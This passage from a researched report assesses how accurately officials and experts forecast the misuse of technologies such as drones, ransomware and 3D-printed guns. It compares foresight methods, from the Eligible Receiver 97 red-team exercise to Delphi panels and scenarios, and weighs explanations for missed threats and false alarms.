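Kott and Perconti's result has a different limit, because they asked only whether a technology would exist. They deliberately ignored how widely people would use it, which they thought depended more on politics and war than on engineering. But use is the main thing to predict when forecasting misuse. An engineer in 2000 might have foreseen a cheap flying camera without foreseeing that smugglers would use it to get contraband into prisons.

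The closest match among official forecasts may be a set that the political scientist Nicholas Miller scored, which Friedman summarises. Miller scored 199 judgements from American intelligence estimates about which countries would seek or build nuclear weapons. The analysts were very overconfident at first and improved over time. But they were watching a limited number of governments, and nuclear programmes take years and need large factories.

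Like Baines and Ferguson's review of Project 2020, all these counts leave out whatever the forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti considered such failures as serious as wrong predictions.

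## Which methods of foresight worked?

Counts of forecasts show how often analysts were right, but rarely which methods they used. Warnings about misuse have come from at least six methods: staging attacks on real systems, questioning panels of experts in several rounds, extending trends from the first known incidents, comparing a new weapon with the attacker's other options, working out what a technology would allow people to do, and writing stories about the future.

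### Live exercises: Eligible Receiver

In a live exercise, a red team attacks a real system with its owner's permission, usually without telling the people who run it. The best-known case is Eligible Receiver 97, in which National Security Agency (NSA) staff broke into US military networks in June 1997.

The idea came from the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, who thought senior officers were ignoring the hackers already getting into military computers. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) recounts that Minihan needed a year to get permission. The lawyers' one condition was that the team of 25 use only equipment and software that anyone could buy.

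In the scenario, North Korean and Iranian hackers wanted to force the United States to lift sanctions. Their first attacks, on the electricity supply and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities and the Hawaiian island of Oahu, took place only on paper. The NSA team then broke into real military telephone, fax and computer networks, starting with those of Pacific Command.

The exercise also included physical attacks, which the public did not learn about for two decades. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes declassified papers in which role players hijack a ship and attackers strike two satellite tracking sites, in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages involved. The papers also list Cuba as an enemy.

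The organisers had set aside two weeks, but the team needed only four days. On the first day it got into the National Military Command Center, which would pass on the president's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, or one like "12345", and team members found other passwords in rubbish bins. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate held out longest, until someone from the team phoned, pretending to be from the Pentagon's computer department, and the person who answered gave him the password.

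The team intercepted and changed messages, deleted files and sent false e-mails. It also intercepted an e-mail in which one officer told his commander, "I don't trust my command-control". According to Kaplan, the only person in the department who responded effectively was a technical officer with a Marine unit in the Pacific, who took his server offline. The team's chief targeting officer later said it had done only about 30 per cent of what it could have. *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) reports that the agency that ran the networks took months to restore them fully.

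The team also found real intruders and traced them to French internet addresses. Kaplan calls them foreign spies. That may be right, but hackers often route their attacks through other countries, as the Pentagon discovered a few months later.

### What did Eligible Receiver prove?

Nobody seriously disputes that the exercise showed that a small team with ordinary tools could disrupt the Pentagon's communications, and that almost nobody there would know what to do.

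A real intrusion soon followed. In February 1998, while American forces were preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers used a well-known software flaw to enter military computers across the country. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides, lists a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case and ordinary hackers as the most likely explanation. The trail led through the United Arab Emirates, Harvard and other places to two 16-year-old boys in California, who may have had help from a hacker in Israel.

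According to the slides, this incident "confirmed" the exercise's findings. It did confirm that the Pentagon had trouble detecting and tracing intruders, but it confirmed nothing about North Korea or Iran, which were the attackers in the exercise only because the organisers had chosen them. The choice of enemy has often followed the politics of the day. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* describes how officials turned their fears to terrorists after the attacks of September 2001, and to Saddam Hussein's Iraq before the invasion of 2003.

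Critics mainly dispute the claim about the power grid. In April 1998, Government Executive's *Demo shows hackers could cripple military networks* repeated a newspaper report that the exercise had "proved" hackers could easily shut down the American grid within days. But the Joint Staff's slides describe that attack as simulated, though "based on assessed vulnerabilities". John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that summer that the team had not taken down the power system, but "we made them prove that they knew how to do it". George Smith objected in Issues in Science and Technology that the Pentagon had never published this proof.

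The story also grew as people repeated it. Prospect's *Electro paranoia* recalls news stories that the team had broken into the electricity networks of Los Angeles, New York and Washington. Of these cities, only Los Angeles is among the targets on the slides.

Smith was even less impressed by the NSA's plan to overload 911 by e-mailing as many people as possible that the number had failed, so that they would all ring it to check. He replied that most people would hear of a real failure on television, that many internet users recognised hoaxes, and that many of the people who relied most on 911 were not online. The plan does look weak, but a later attack did not depend on alarming people. In October 2016, a link that an Arizona teenager had posted online exploited a flaw in iPhones to make them dial 911 repeatedly, and police in one Phoenix suburb received more than 100 calls within minutes.

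The exercise's electricity scenario resembled the 2015 attack in Ukraine, where the attackers used the power companies' control systems to cut the electricity. They also flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls. But they hit substations that lower the voltage for local distribution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, and the power was back within hours. *Why "crashing the grid" doesn't keep cyber experts awake at night* (Axios, 2018) quotes a homeland security official as saying that "the thing called the grid does not exist", because North America has five connected grids made up of many smaller systems. The planners' slides describe regional attacks, a more modest claim than the newspapers made. But no power company took part in the exercise, so the organisers could not test how fast engineers would restore the supply.

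Eligible Receiver had more influence on policy than almost any written warning. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, which later grew into Cyber Command. Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, told Sobczak there had been a "flurry of activity" before other priorities took over.

Lin also said that if the red team wins a large exercise too early, the organisers often restart it with restrictions on that team, because they have other things to practise. A reader of the final report may then underestimate the danger. The opposite mistake is to assume that somebody will exploit every weakness a red team finds. The US Army unit that used small drones against defenders in 2008 found a weakness that Islamic State later exploited. The researchers who ordered fragments of a pandemic virus from 38 suppliers also found a real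 gap, but no terrorist is known to have used it.

### Expert surveys in rounds

RAND developed the Delphi method, which became widely known in the 1960s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and often anonymously. The organiser shows them a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again, for perhaps three or four rounds. This prevents a senior or talkative member from dominating the group, but it can also push people towards the majority view without a good reason.

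William Tafoya, an FBI agent who taught at the bureau's academy, used the Delphi method to forecast the future of policing. He chose eight scholars and seven police experts from 300 names produced by a 1984 telephone survey. The panel listed the important topics in the first round and judged 25 statements in the next three. They agreed on 17 of the statements, according to the abstract of Tafoya's *Delphi Forecast of the Future of Law Enforcement* (1986).

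In *Future of High-Technology Crime*, Coutorie (1995) surveyed a panel of nine people with police backgrounds and a panel of seven skilled hackers, some of whom had broken the law. Each panel answered three rounds of questions about the following ten years without seeing the other's answers.

The table shows scores for the dated forecasts from both studies. Two of Tafoya's come from a talk he gave to California police chiefs, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Police Chiefs Warned of Crimes of the Future*. In the talk, he presented his forecasts as the consensus of his 15 experts.

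| Panel | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tafoya | Computer crime threatens the American economy and security by 1990 | West German hackers sold material from American military computers to the KGB in the late 1980s, but large economic losses came later | Partial hit |
| Tafoya | White supremacists commit 50% more terrorist acts by 1995 than in 1984 | The FBI's count of all terrorist incidents in the United States fell from 13 to one, but that one was the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people | Partial hit |
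| Tafoya | Massive urban disorder by 1999, worse than in the 1960s | More than 50 people died in the Los Angeles riots of 1992, but there was no nationwide wave | Partial hit |
| Tafoya | Big police departments no longer need universities for major research in about 60 years | Too early to judge | Open case |
| Coutorie, police | Criminals mainly use computers as tools for other crimes | Auction fraud made up more than 60% of complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2005 | Hit |
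| Coutorie, hackers | Computers and stored data are the more likely targets | In 2005 a break-in at the payment processor CardSystems exposed up to 40 million card accounts, but far more people reported fraud | Partial hit |
| Coutorie, both | More computer-assisted fraud, counterfeiting, piracy and attacks on computers | All four were widespread by 2005 | Hit |

It is generous to credit the panel's forecast about white supremacists, because Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, mainly hated the federal government, though he admired a white-supremacist novel. The panel correctly predicted that the main danger in 1995 would come from Americans, but it was wrong to expect more attacks.

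The forecast of riots shows how the mood of the time can influence a panel. Tafoya (1990) supported the forecast in *Rioting in the Streets* by citing America's growing foreign debt, high unemployment among black and Hispanic people, racist violence and the decline of the nuclear family. Some of these factors mattered in the Los Angeles riots, which began after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten a black motorist, Rodney King. But the economy then improved, crime fell, and the worst disorder of 1999 was probably the protests against a trade meeting in Seattle, where nobody died. Tafoya had said better policing might prevent the riots, and many departments adopted the community policing he recommended. His supporters could therefore argue that the warning helped, but nobody can test this.

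He was less accurate about who the new computer criminals would be. He told the police chiefs to expect men in $500 suits with gold Rolexes and laptops in Gucci cases, but in the Pentagon case of February 1998, the FBI served its warrants on two schoolboys.

Coutorie's panels did better, partly because they made broad claims about crimes that already existed. Their disagreement was more useful than their consensus. The police expected fraud by computer, which became a main form of cybercrime through investment scams. The hackers expected attacks on computers and data, which became another through ransomware. A police force that had asked only its own officers would have heard about the fraud but not the attacks.

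Delphi therefore depends heavily on who is on the panel. Critics have also complained for decades that vague questions produce vague agreement, and that laypeople often give much the same answers as experts. The method can still help when people define its terms carefully. The British Home Office's *The future of netcrime now*, which used a Delphi panel in the early 2000s, included networked domestic appliances among the devices involved in computer crime. About ten years later, attackers were using hijacked home cameras to flood websites with traffic.

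### Extrapolation from the first incidents

Extrapolation starts with a crime that has already happened a few times. The analyst asks whether it works, whether others can copy it and whether anything is likely to stop them, and then predicts more of it.

Predicting from misuse that has already begun has the best record of the six methods. The Defense Science Board was right in 1996 about organised crime and foreign espionage, where officials already had confirmed cases. The FBI's 2012 paper on Bitcoin made seven correct predictions by describing what thieves and drug dealers had begun to do. Attackers were already using AI when Britain's cyber agency correctly predicted that they would use it more.

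The method fails when the analyst picks the wrong incident. Aum Shinrikyo's 1993 experiment with a remote-controlled helicopter fitted the later fear that terrorists would spray germs from drones, but no terrorist is known to have done so. The method also fails when the analyst picks the right incident but underestimates it. In 2012, Europol's partners knew about fake police fines of €100 but did not imagine criminals using the same trick to extort a whole hospital.

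Extrapolation also cannot predict the first case of anything. Nobody could have used it in 1996 to foresee fake American activists on Facebook.

### Comparison with the attacker's other options

An analyst can start with what the attacker wants and list every way of getting it. A new technology matters only if it is cheaper, safer or more effective than the old methods for at least some attackers.

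One method that worked was comparing a new technology with the means criminals and terrorists already had. RAND's 2008 study of drones is the fullest example, and "niche threat" remained a fair description of drone terrorism in American cities for many years. Europol's Victoria Baines reasoned similarly in 2013 when she said that criminals were more likely to get guns by traditional routes than by 3D printing them, and most still use those routes. The same reasoning helps explain why terrorists have used knives and vehicles rather than engineered viruses.

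Comparing a new technology with its alternatives is a good defence against alarm, but the conclusions hold only as long as the assumptions about cost do. RAND's were out of date within about five years, once anyone could buy a quadcopter. The comparison also has to include the right alternatives. People who compared a printed pistol with a stolen one were right that criminals would prefer the stolen one, but they left out the option of printing a small part to turn the stolen pistol into a machine gun, which some criminals then did.

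### Reasoning from how a technology works

Engineers and scientists can sometimes predict a misuse before anyone has tried it. They look at what a design allows, find the obstacle that protects potential victims, and ask what would remove it.

In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung worked out how ransomware could use public-key encryption. Theirs was the most exact misuse forecast covered here, but it came 17 years before CryptoLocker, and they were academics rather than agency staff. In 1986 a witness from Congress's technology office also correctly said that manufacturers could make a gun that metal detectors would miss. Cryptographers warned in 1997 that a store of spare encryption keys would attract intruders, and Chinese hackers later broke into American wiretap systems for similar reasons.

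This kind of reasoning shows what is possible, but not whether anyone will want to do it or have the skill to. The scientists who advised the CIA in 2003 may have been right about the weapons genetic engineering could eventually produce, but none is known to exist. Dennis Gormley understood in about 2005 how to convert a kit aeroplane, but assumed that a useful drone had to carry a heavy load.

### Scenario exercises

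A scenario team collects trends, combines them into several stories and asks what could go wrong in each. Project 2020 used this method to anticipate cloud-based attacks and the criminal use of drones, but it left out ransomware. In its exercise on electronic cash, RAND foresaw police finding a drug dealer's money on a computer, but assumed that a company would always issue the money. A 2004 American intelligence scenario described a new caliphate with online followers, but one less brutal than Islamic State.

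Scenarios can combine social and technical changes that a narrower study would treat separately. But a team can write a convincing scenario about almost anything, and readers may mistake vivid details for evidence.

Evidence that such work improves decisions is scarce. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, from a group that wants foreign policy to rely more on evidence, found little proof that foresight methods work and little interest among practitioners in finding out, which it called "a yellow light, not a red one". The think tank CNAS (2017) was more confident that forecasting research had produced proven techniques for defence and foreign policy. The two views are compatible because most of the strong evidence is about numerical forecasts of political events, including those from prediction markets, rather than stories about future crime.

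### Plans for a permanent forecasting system

All six methods usually produce a single report, which goes out of date. The US National Research Council proposed a remedy in two reports called *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, the first published in 2010. The Defense Intelligence Agency and another part of the Pentagon had asked for help avoiding technological surprise.

The council wanted a permanent system that would keep updating its forecasts, according to a summary by New Space Economy, a website about the space industry. Its main recommendations were to:

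- combine several methods, because none was reliable alone
- include young researchers, hobbyists, entrepreneurs and people outside the United States, because established experts tend to share assumptions
- write stories about possible futures and work backwards to the steps that would lead to them
- choose "signposts", such as a price falling below a certain level, and watch for them
- keep old forecasts and check why they failed

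This advice fits drones and ransomware well. Hobbyists were flying cheap quadcopters before most armies took them seriously, and the drones' price would have been an obvious signpost. For ransomware, anyone who had read Young and Yung could have watched for electronic money that worked without a bank. Bitcoin met that condition in 2009, four years before CryptoLocker. But signposts are easy to choose in hindsight, and a real system in 2009 would have been tracking hundreds of them.

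In a 2016 study, Sylak-Glassman and colleagues found that federal staff wanted tools that track and summarise current technology more than tools that predict the future. Staff inside and outside the intelligence agencies distrusted automated tools and insisted that a human analyst interpret the results. None of the final decision-makers worked closely with a forecasting tool.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality already had a regular system of roughly the kind the council wanted, but for medicine. It looked for treatments one or two years from approval and updated its reports every six months. That is much easier than forecasting crime, since drug companies have to tell regulators what they are developing.

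The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, paid for parts of a broader system. Its FUSE programme tried to detect emerging technologies automatically from scientific papers and patents, while ForeST combined many experts' judgements about future technical milestones. ForeST supported SciCast, a public prediction market that George Mason University ran until 2015, and its organisers scored the forecasts. But predicting when a technology will reach a milestone is different from predicting who will misuse it. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a complete system like the council's, or of any permanent system for forecasting misuse.

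### Comparing the six methods

The evidence for ranking these methods is thin. It includes one famous live exercise, two small Delphi studies of crime, and a handful of cases for each of the other methods. No agency is known to have given the same question about misuse to several teams, each using a different method, and later checked which was right. Coutorie came closest, but he compared two kinds of expert rather than two methods.

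The forecasters also had different aims. Minihan wanted to shock generals into action, RAND wanted to advise on spending, and Europol's team wanted to make people think. Extrapolation looks accurate partly because analysts use it on the easiest questions. Many forecasters mixed methods, so some cases could reasonably go in a different row of the table. The table's judgements are therefore rough, and anyone making them already knows how the cases turned out.

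| Method | Kind of misuse | Actor | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live exercises and red teams | Right about break-ins and small drones | Chosen by the organisers, so not a real forecast | Right for the Pentagon's networks, unproven for the power grid | Showed what was already possible, but not when it would happen |
| Delphi panels | Right in broad terms | Mixed | Too high for riots | Mixed, and easiest to score because the panels gave dates |
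| Extrapolation from first incidents | Usually right, but only for known crimes | Usually right | Often too low | Best of the six, mostly over a few years |
| Comparison with other options | Right about several uses of drones, but missed scouting and smuggling | Fairly good | Right for American cities, too low for Iraq | Seldom dated, and soon overtaken by falling prices |
| Reasoning from how a technology works | The most exact, as with ransomware | Rarely named | Rarely stated | Poor, sometimes more than ten years early |
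| Scenario exercises | Mixed, with some large omissions | Often invented or vague | Rarely stated | Too early for new consumer products |

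## Why were some misuses missed and others overstated?

Researchers have offered four main explanations. Agencies may focus too much on mass murder, study each technology separately, misjudge what attackers want from a weapon, or fear being blamed for failing to warn more than for raising a false alarm. Most of this research concerns terrorism, so it is a weaker guide to ordinary crime.

### Looking for mass casualties

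In a chapter of *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018), a book from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, C. Wes Spain asks why so many predicted attacks never happened. He describes research by Susan Wright on how the fear of biological terrorism took hold in Washington in the 1990s. One senior intelligence official complained that emergency exercises always involved a chemical or biological attack and never a conventional one. The official thought money spent on the worst case could leave less for measures that would save more lives.

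The early studies of drones fit this explanation, since they discussed germs sprayed over cities but overlooked parcels flown into prisons. Wes Spain gives another example. In June 2015 the American government's personnel office announced that hackers had broken into its network, and officials later estimated they had taken the records of 21.5 million people. Government auditors had called federal computer security a high-risk area since the late 1990s. But officials found it easier to warn of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" than to replace old computers, according to Adam Elkus, a commentator quoted in Spain's chapter.

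Project 2020 does not fit this explanation. Europol's team was studying cybercrime, and many of the seventeen activities it listed were ways to make money, yet it left out ransomware.

Some of the imbalance is also reasonable. A plot to kill thousands of people deserves more attention than a plot to steal millions of dollars, and intelligence agencies can usually leave fraud to the police. Intelligence agencies' neglect of a crime matters most when the police overlook it too, as they did with devices that turn pistols into machine guns.

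### Studying one technology at a time

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and technology, distinguishes between closed and open innovation. Governments keep closed technologies such as nuclear weapons to themselves, but anyone can buy open ones and experiment with them. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), Cronin argues that open innovation leads people to invent "surprise combinations" that the original designers never intended.

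*Terror and Technology from Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) describes a case from Mogadishu in October 1993. Somali fighters used handheld radios, mobile phones and runners, none of them weapons, to gather whole neighbourhoods against an American raid. This surprised the American commanders.

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes surprises that depend on several technologies as the hardest to forecast. Ransomware fits this explanation best. It needed both strong encryption and a currency that police could not easily block, and the FBI described Bitcoin and ransomware in separate documents in 2012. Similarly, 3D-printed conversion devices are fitted to ordinary pistols, and Islamic State's drones at Mosul did much of their damage by guiding car bombs and mortars.

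The way agencies train analysts may contribute. Rob Johnston, who studied the working culture of American intelligence analysts, concluded that years in one field teach experts to recognise its patterns but draw their attention away from everything else. Just Security's *Hyping the Terrorist Threat* similarly argues that analysts who each follow a single terrorist group tend to stress what that group can do without comparing it with other threats.

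Drone deliveries to prisons don't fit this explanation well. A smuggler needs only a drone and a parcel, so a specialist who knew only about drones could have thought of this use.

Combinations of technologies are also hard to study because there are so many. Ten technologies make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most of them are harmless. At a National Academies symposium on technological surprise, one participant advised actively searching for unusual combinations, but an agency would still need a way to choose which ones to study.

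### Simple and reliable weapons

Many forecasts assumed that terrorists would want the most destructive weapon they could get, but researchers who study terrorists' choices think most terrorists want weapons that are easy to obtain and likely to work. In a 2003 study, John Parachini found that very few groups had the skills and equipment to do as much harm with unconventional weapons as with ordinary explosives. By his count, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in all ten of its biological attacks.

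Even an old and proven weapon can be harder to use than warnings suggest. Officials have feared for decades that terrorists would shoot down airliners with shoulder-fired missiles. According to a 2011 State Department count, such missiles had hit 40 civilian aircraft since 1975, about one a year, and killed more than 800 people. To carry out such an attack, a group needs a working missile, a trained operator, a suitable place to fire from and a reason to prefer the missile to a bomb on board.

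In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin sees "some truth" in the claim that terrorists always stick to guns and bombs, but she expects cheap digital technology to change their habits. Her main historical example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 and shops in Oregon once sold for 36 cents a pound. According to War on the Rocks, she counted 1,291 reported bombings, and the vast majority took place within 150 miles of an explosives factory. This suggests that access mattered, although factories probably also stood near the cities and railways that bombers wanted to attack.

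Terrorists' preference for simple weapons helps explain why the 2008 forecast of biological terrorism failed and why Islamic State chose quadcopters over cruise missiles. It does not explain why Aum kept trying difficult weapons after repeated failures, eventually killing people with sarin. Parachini thought some leaders were fascinated by poison and disease.

Deborah Avant raised a broader objection in her review of Cronin's book for *ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021). Low cost, ease of use and portability attract attackers, but they also make a technology useful to everyone else, so many harmless products would meet Cronin's criteria. The criteria are more useful for ruling threats out. An agency that applied them in 2008 would have had reason to lower its estimate of the likelihood of a biological attack.

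### The penalty for silence

In *Simplicity and Spook* (2005), the political scientist John Mueller lists American alarms since 1945 that turned out to be exaggerated. After communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, many people feared that Italy and France would be next. In 1960 the CIA projected that the Soviet economy might be three times the size of America's by 2000, but the Soviet Union collapsed before then. Mueller suspects that Americans overestimated these threats because Pearl Harbor had taught them never to underestimate an enemy again.

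These cases show a habit of exaggeration but don't explain it. Wes Spain suggests that officials exaggerate because they have many excuses for warning of an attack that never comes but none for failing to warn of a real one. Alarm can also bring money. Wright found that belief in a huge biological threat helped justify large new defence programmes under President Clinton. Analysts have a personal incentive as well. They told Johnston that their promotions depended on how many daily reports they wrote and whether senior officials noticed them, and senior officials seldom notice a report that a threat is small.

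Some threats may have been overstated because the people warning of them wanted action. The commissioners who made the 2008 forecast, which proved to be a false alarm, wanted Congress to act. Critics of the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" have made much the same argument about warnings of cyber attacks.

But several agencies avoided raising alarm even when they could have gained from it. The ATF played down the Glock scare of 1986. RAND called drones a "niche threat" in a study for a Pentagon agency whose job is to counter weapons of mass destruction.

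Fear of blame also explains omissions poorly, because an agency worried about being blamed for staying silent should have warned about ransomware too. Perhaps officials expect blame only for disasters the public can already imagine. Mueller accepts in PRIO's *The Dangers of Alarmism* that people sometimes underestimate threats, as many did with Hitler's Germany. Nobody appears to have tested whether agencies with more money at stake raise more false alarms.

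### Did warnings prevent the attacks?

Agencies can reply that some apparent false alarms were successes. If a warning leads people to stop an attack, the forecast will look wrong. Researchers call this the "paradox of warning" (Kern, Gustafson and Hansen, 2026, *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*).

Evidence from the attackers, such as captured plans or prisoners' explanations of why they gave up, would be the easiest way to show that acting on a warning prevented misuse. Comparing places that acted on a warning with similar places that ignored it would also help.

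There is some evidence that training reduced the harm from drones. Islamic State's drones killed Iraqi soldiers at Mosul but no Americans, many of whom had trained to recognise them. However, the Iraqis also did most of the fighting at the front, so the training may explain only part of the difference. Wes Spain accepts that government action has made shoulder-fired missiles harder for terrorists to get and use, but doubts that this fully explains why the missiles have done so much less harm than predicted.

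Warnings may have prevented an attack with an engineered disease, but no known plot could provide evidence that they did. Such evidence could emerge if someone reveals a secret plot.

### When is a false alarm worth its cost?

A forecast can be wrong most of the time and still be worth acting on. Suppose that a precaution costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If p is the yearly risk of the disaster, the precaution pays for itself when:

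p × 0.5 × $1,000 billion > $1 billion

The precaution is worth buying whenever p, the chance of such an outbreak in a given year, is above 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, whose median estimates for an outbreak of roughly that size in 2028 were 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. On those figures the precaution would be just about worth buying, even though almost every year would pass without an outbreak.

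The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the precaution halves the risk. Agencies would need to show how much their measures reduce the danger, and almost nobody can do that for rare disasters. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert, pointed out in 1999 that the calculation can also justify acting against almost any threat, however unlikely, if the imagined disaster is terrible enough.

False alarms can also do great harm. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but American forces found none after they invaded. The estimate helped the government justify the war, though there were other reasons for it. The war killed almost 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Mueller adds that overreaction to terrorism can cause damage that terrorists could never cause on their own.

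Repeated warnings may also lead people to ignore later ones. Richard Clarke, who coordinated American counterterrorism policy before September 2001, said a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings.

### Were the secret assessments better?

The public record probably makes agencies look worse than they are. Political scientist Amy Zegart points out in *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) that intelligence failures are often public while successes are often secret.

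Agencies could show that their classified forecasts were better by releasing old ones for comparison with public warnings from the same time. The Iraq estimate allows such a comparison. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee found that the public version had left out many of the caveats in the classified one. The classified version was more careful, but its main conclusion was as wrong as the public version's.

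For criminal misuse, the closest thing to such evidence is the FBI's leaked 2012 assessment of Bitcoin. It was calmer and more accurate than most public warnings, but one paper can't show what the other secret files contain.

### From a warning to a prepared unit

Officials can have a good warning and still be unprepared. In Immerman and colleagues'* collection, Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, examines the best-known example, the attacks of September 11, 2001. Several officials had imagined beforehand that terrorists might hijack an aircraft and crash it into a target. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responsible for the security of American airliners, knew of the possibility but saw no sign that any group was planning it. In 1994 it had noted that hijackers could threaten a crew with short knives, which passengers were allowed to carry.

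The FAA also passed warnings to airlines, writing as many as 105 intelligence summaries for their executives between April and 11 September 2001. Almost half mentioned al-Qaeda or Osama bin Laden. The FAA told airlines to be alert but did not tighten security at checkpoints or on board.

Marrin attributes the failure to tighten airline security before the September 11 attacks mainly to its cost. Airlines had resisted expensive security for years, and the FAA's duties included promoting the industry as well as protecting it. No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, so officials thought they had hijacking under control. The head of the FAA did not routinely read the daily intelligence. Marrin concludes that better analysis would not have prevented the attacks unless it had uncovered details of the plot.

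Marrin takes many of these facts from the official 9/11 Commission, which matters because he is a former CIA analyst and might be expected to blame policymakers. The commission also criticised the CIA, complaining that its counterterrorism centre had never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon.

Langan Riekhof and Lin list other reasons why leaders ignore warnings. The warning may come too early, the event may seem unlikely, or more urgent problems may take up their time. Some leaders dismiss experts whose message does not suit their plans.

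Even an accurate forecast can fail to help if it comes at the wrong time. British intelligence correctly warned of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, but too late. With new technology, warnings are more likely to come too early. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, pointed out that when a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controls. By the time the harms are obvious, controls have become slow and expensive.

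The US Army had guides to Islamic State's drones, but the Iraqi units at the front in Mosul did not have enough equipment to stop the drones.

### Hindsight and the search for signals

After an attack, investigators usually find clues that somebody overlooked. This happens so often that the political scientist James Wirtz has called it the "First Law of Intelligence Failure". But by then investigators know what to look for, and they seldom check how many similar clues were not followed by an attack.

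Kern and colleagues tried to make that check by analysing about 45,000 declassified messages to and from American diplomats, written between 1973 and 1979 and related to Afghanistan or Iran. The Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan both surprised Washington in 1979. The researchers treated the quiet years up to the mid-1970s as a period of success, because no disaster happened and nobody raised a false alarm.

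A language model turned each message into a list of 1,024 numbers that represented its meaning, so that messages on similar subjects had similar numbers. The researchers then searched for two things:

- single messages that differed sharply from others sent around the same time, which might be overlooked signals
- sudden shifts in the overall content from month to month, which might appear if somebody "connected the dots"

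Unusual messages did not cluster before the two crises, and were slightly more common in the first half of the period. One from 1978 reported that Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon lead Iran's revolution, was getting weapons from Libya. But another was about dried apricots, and others from 1973 and 1976 described student protests and labour unrest that did not develop into anything larger. Shifts in overall content became more frequent as the crises approached, but they were not exceptionally large.

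This suggests that useful signals did not stand out from the many others that led nowhere. It does not prove that there were no signals, since the message about Khomeini looks like one. The study covers only two crises and one source of information, without the secret reports that intelligence analysts would have read. Searching for unusual messages can also turn up some that are not warnings and miss vital warnings written in ordinary language.

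Hindsight also affects how we judge forecasts about technology. In 2012 a fake police fine of €100 was one of many minor frauds, and it looks like an obvious signal now only because ransomware grew. Nobody has counted the equally promising signals from that year that led to nothing.

Hindsight weakens all four explanations. Researchers developed them after they knew which warnings had failed, and they can attribute almost any miss to too little imagination and almost any false alarm to too much. Kern and colleagues suggest an experiment to avoid this problem. One group of analysts would secretly mark the signals they considered important before anyone knew the outcome, and a control group would judge the same material without looking for signals. Kern and colleagues are not sure the experiment is feasible.
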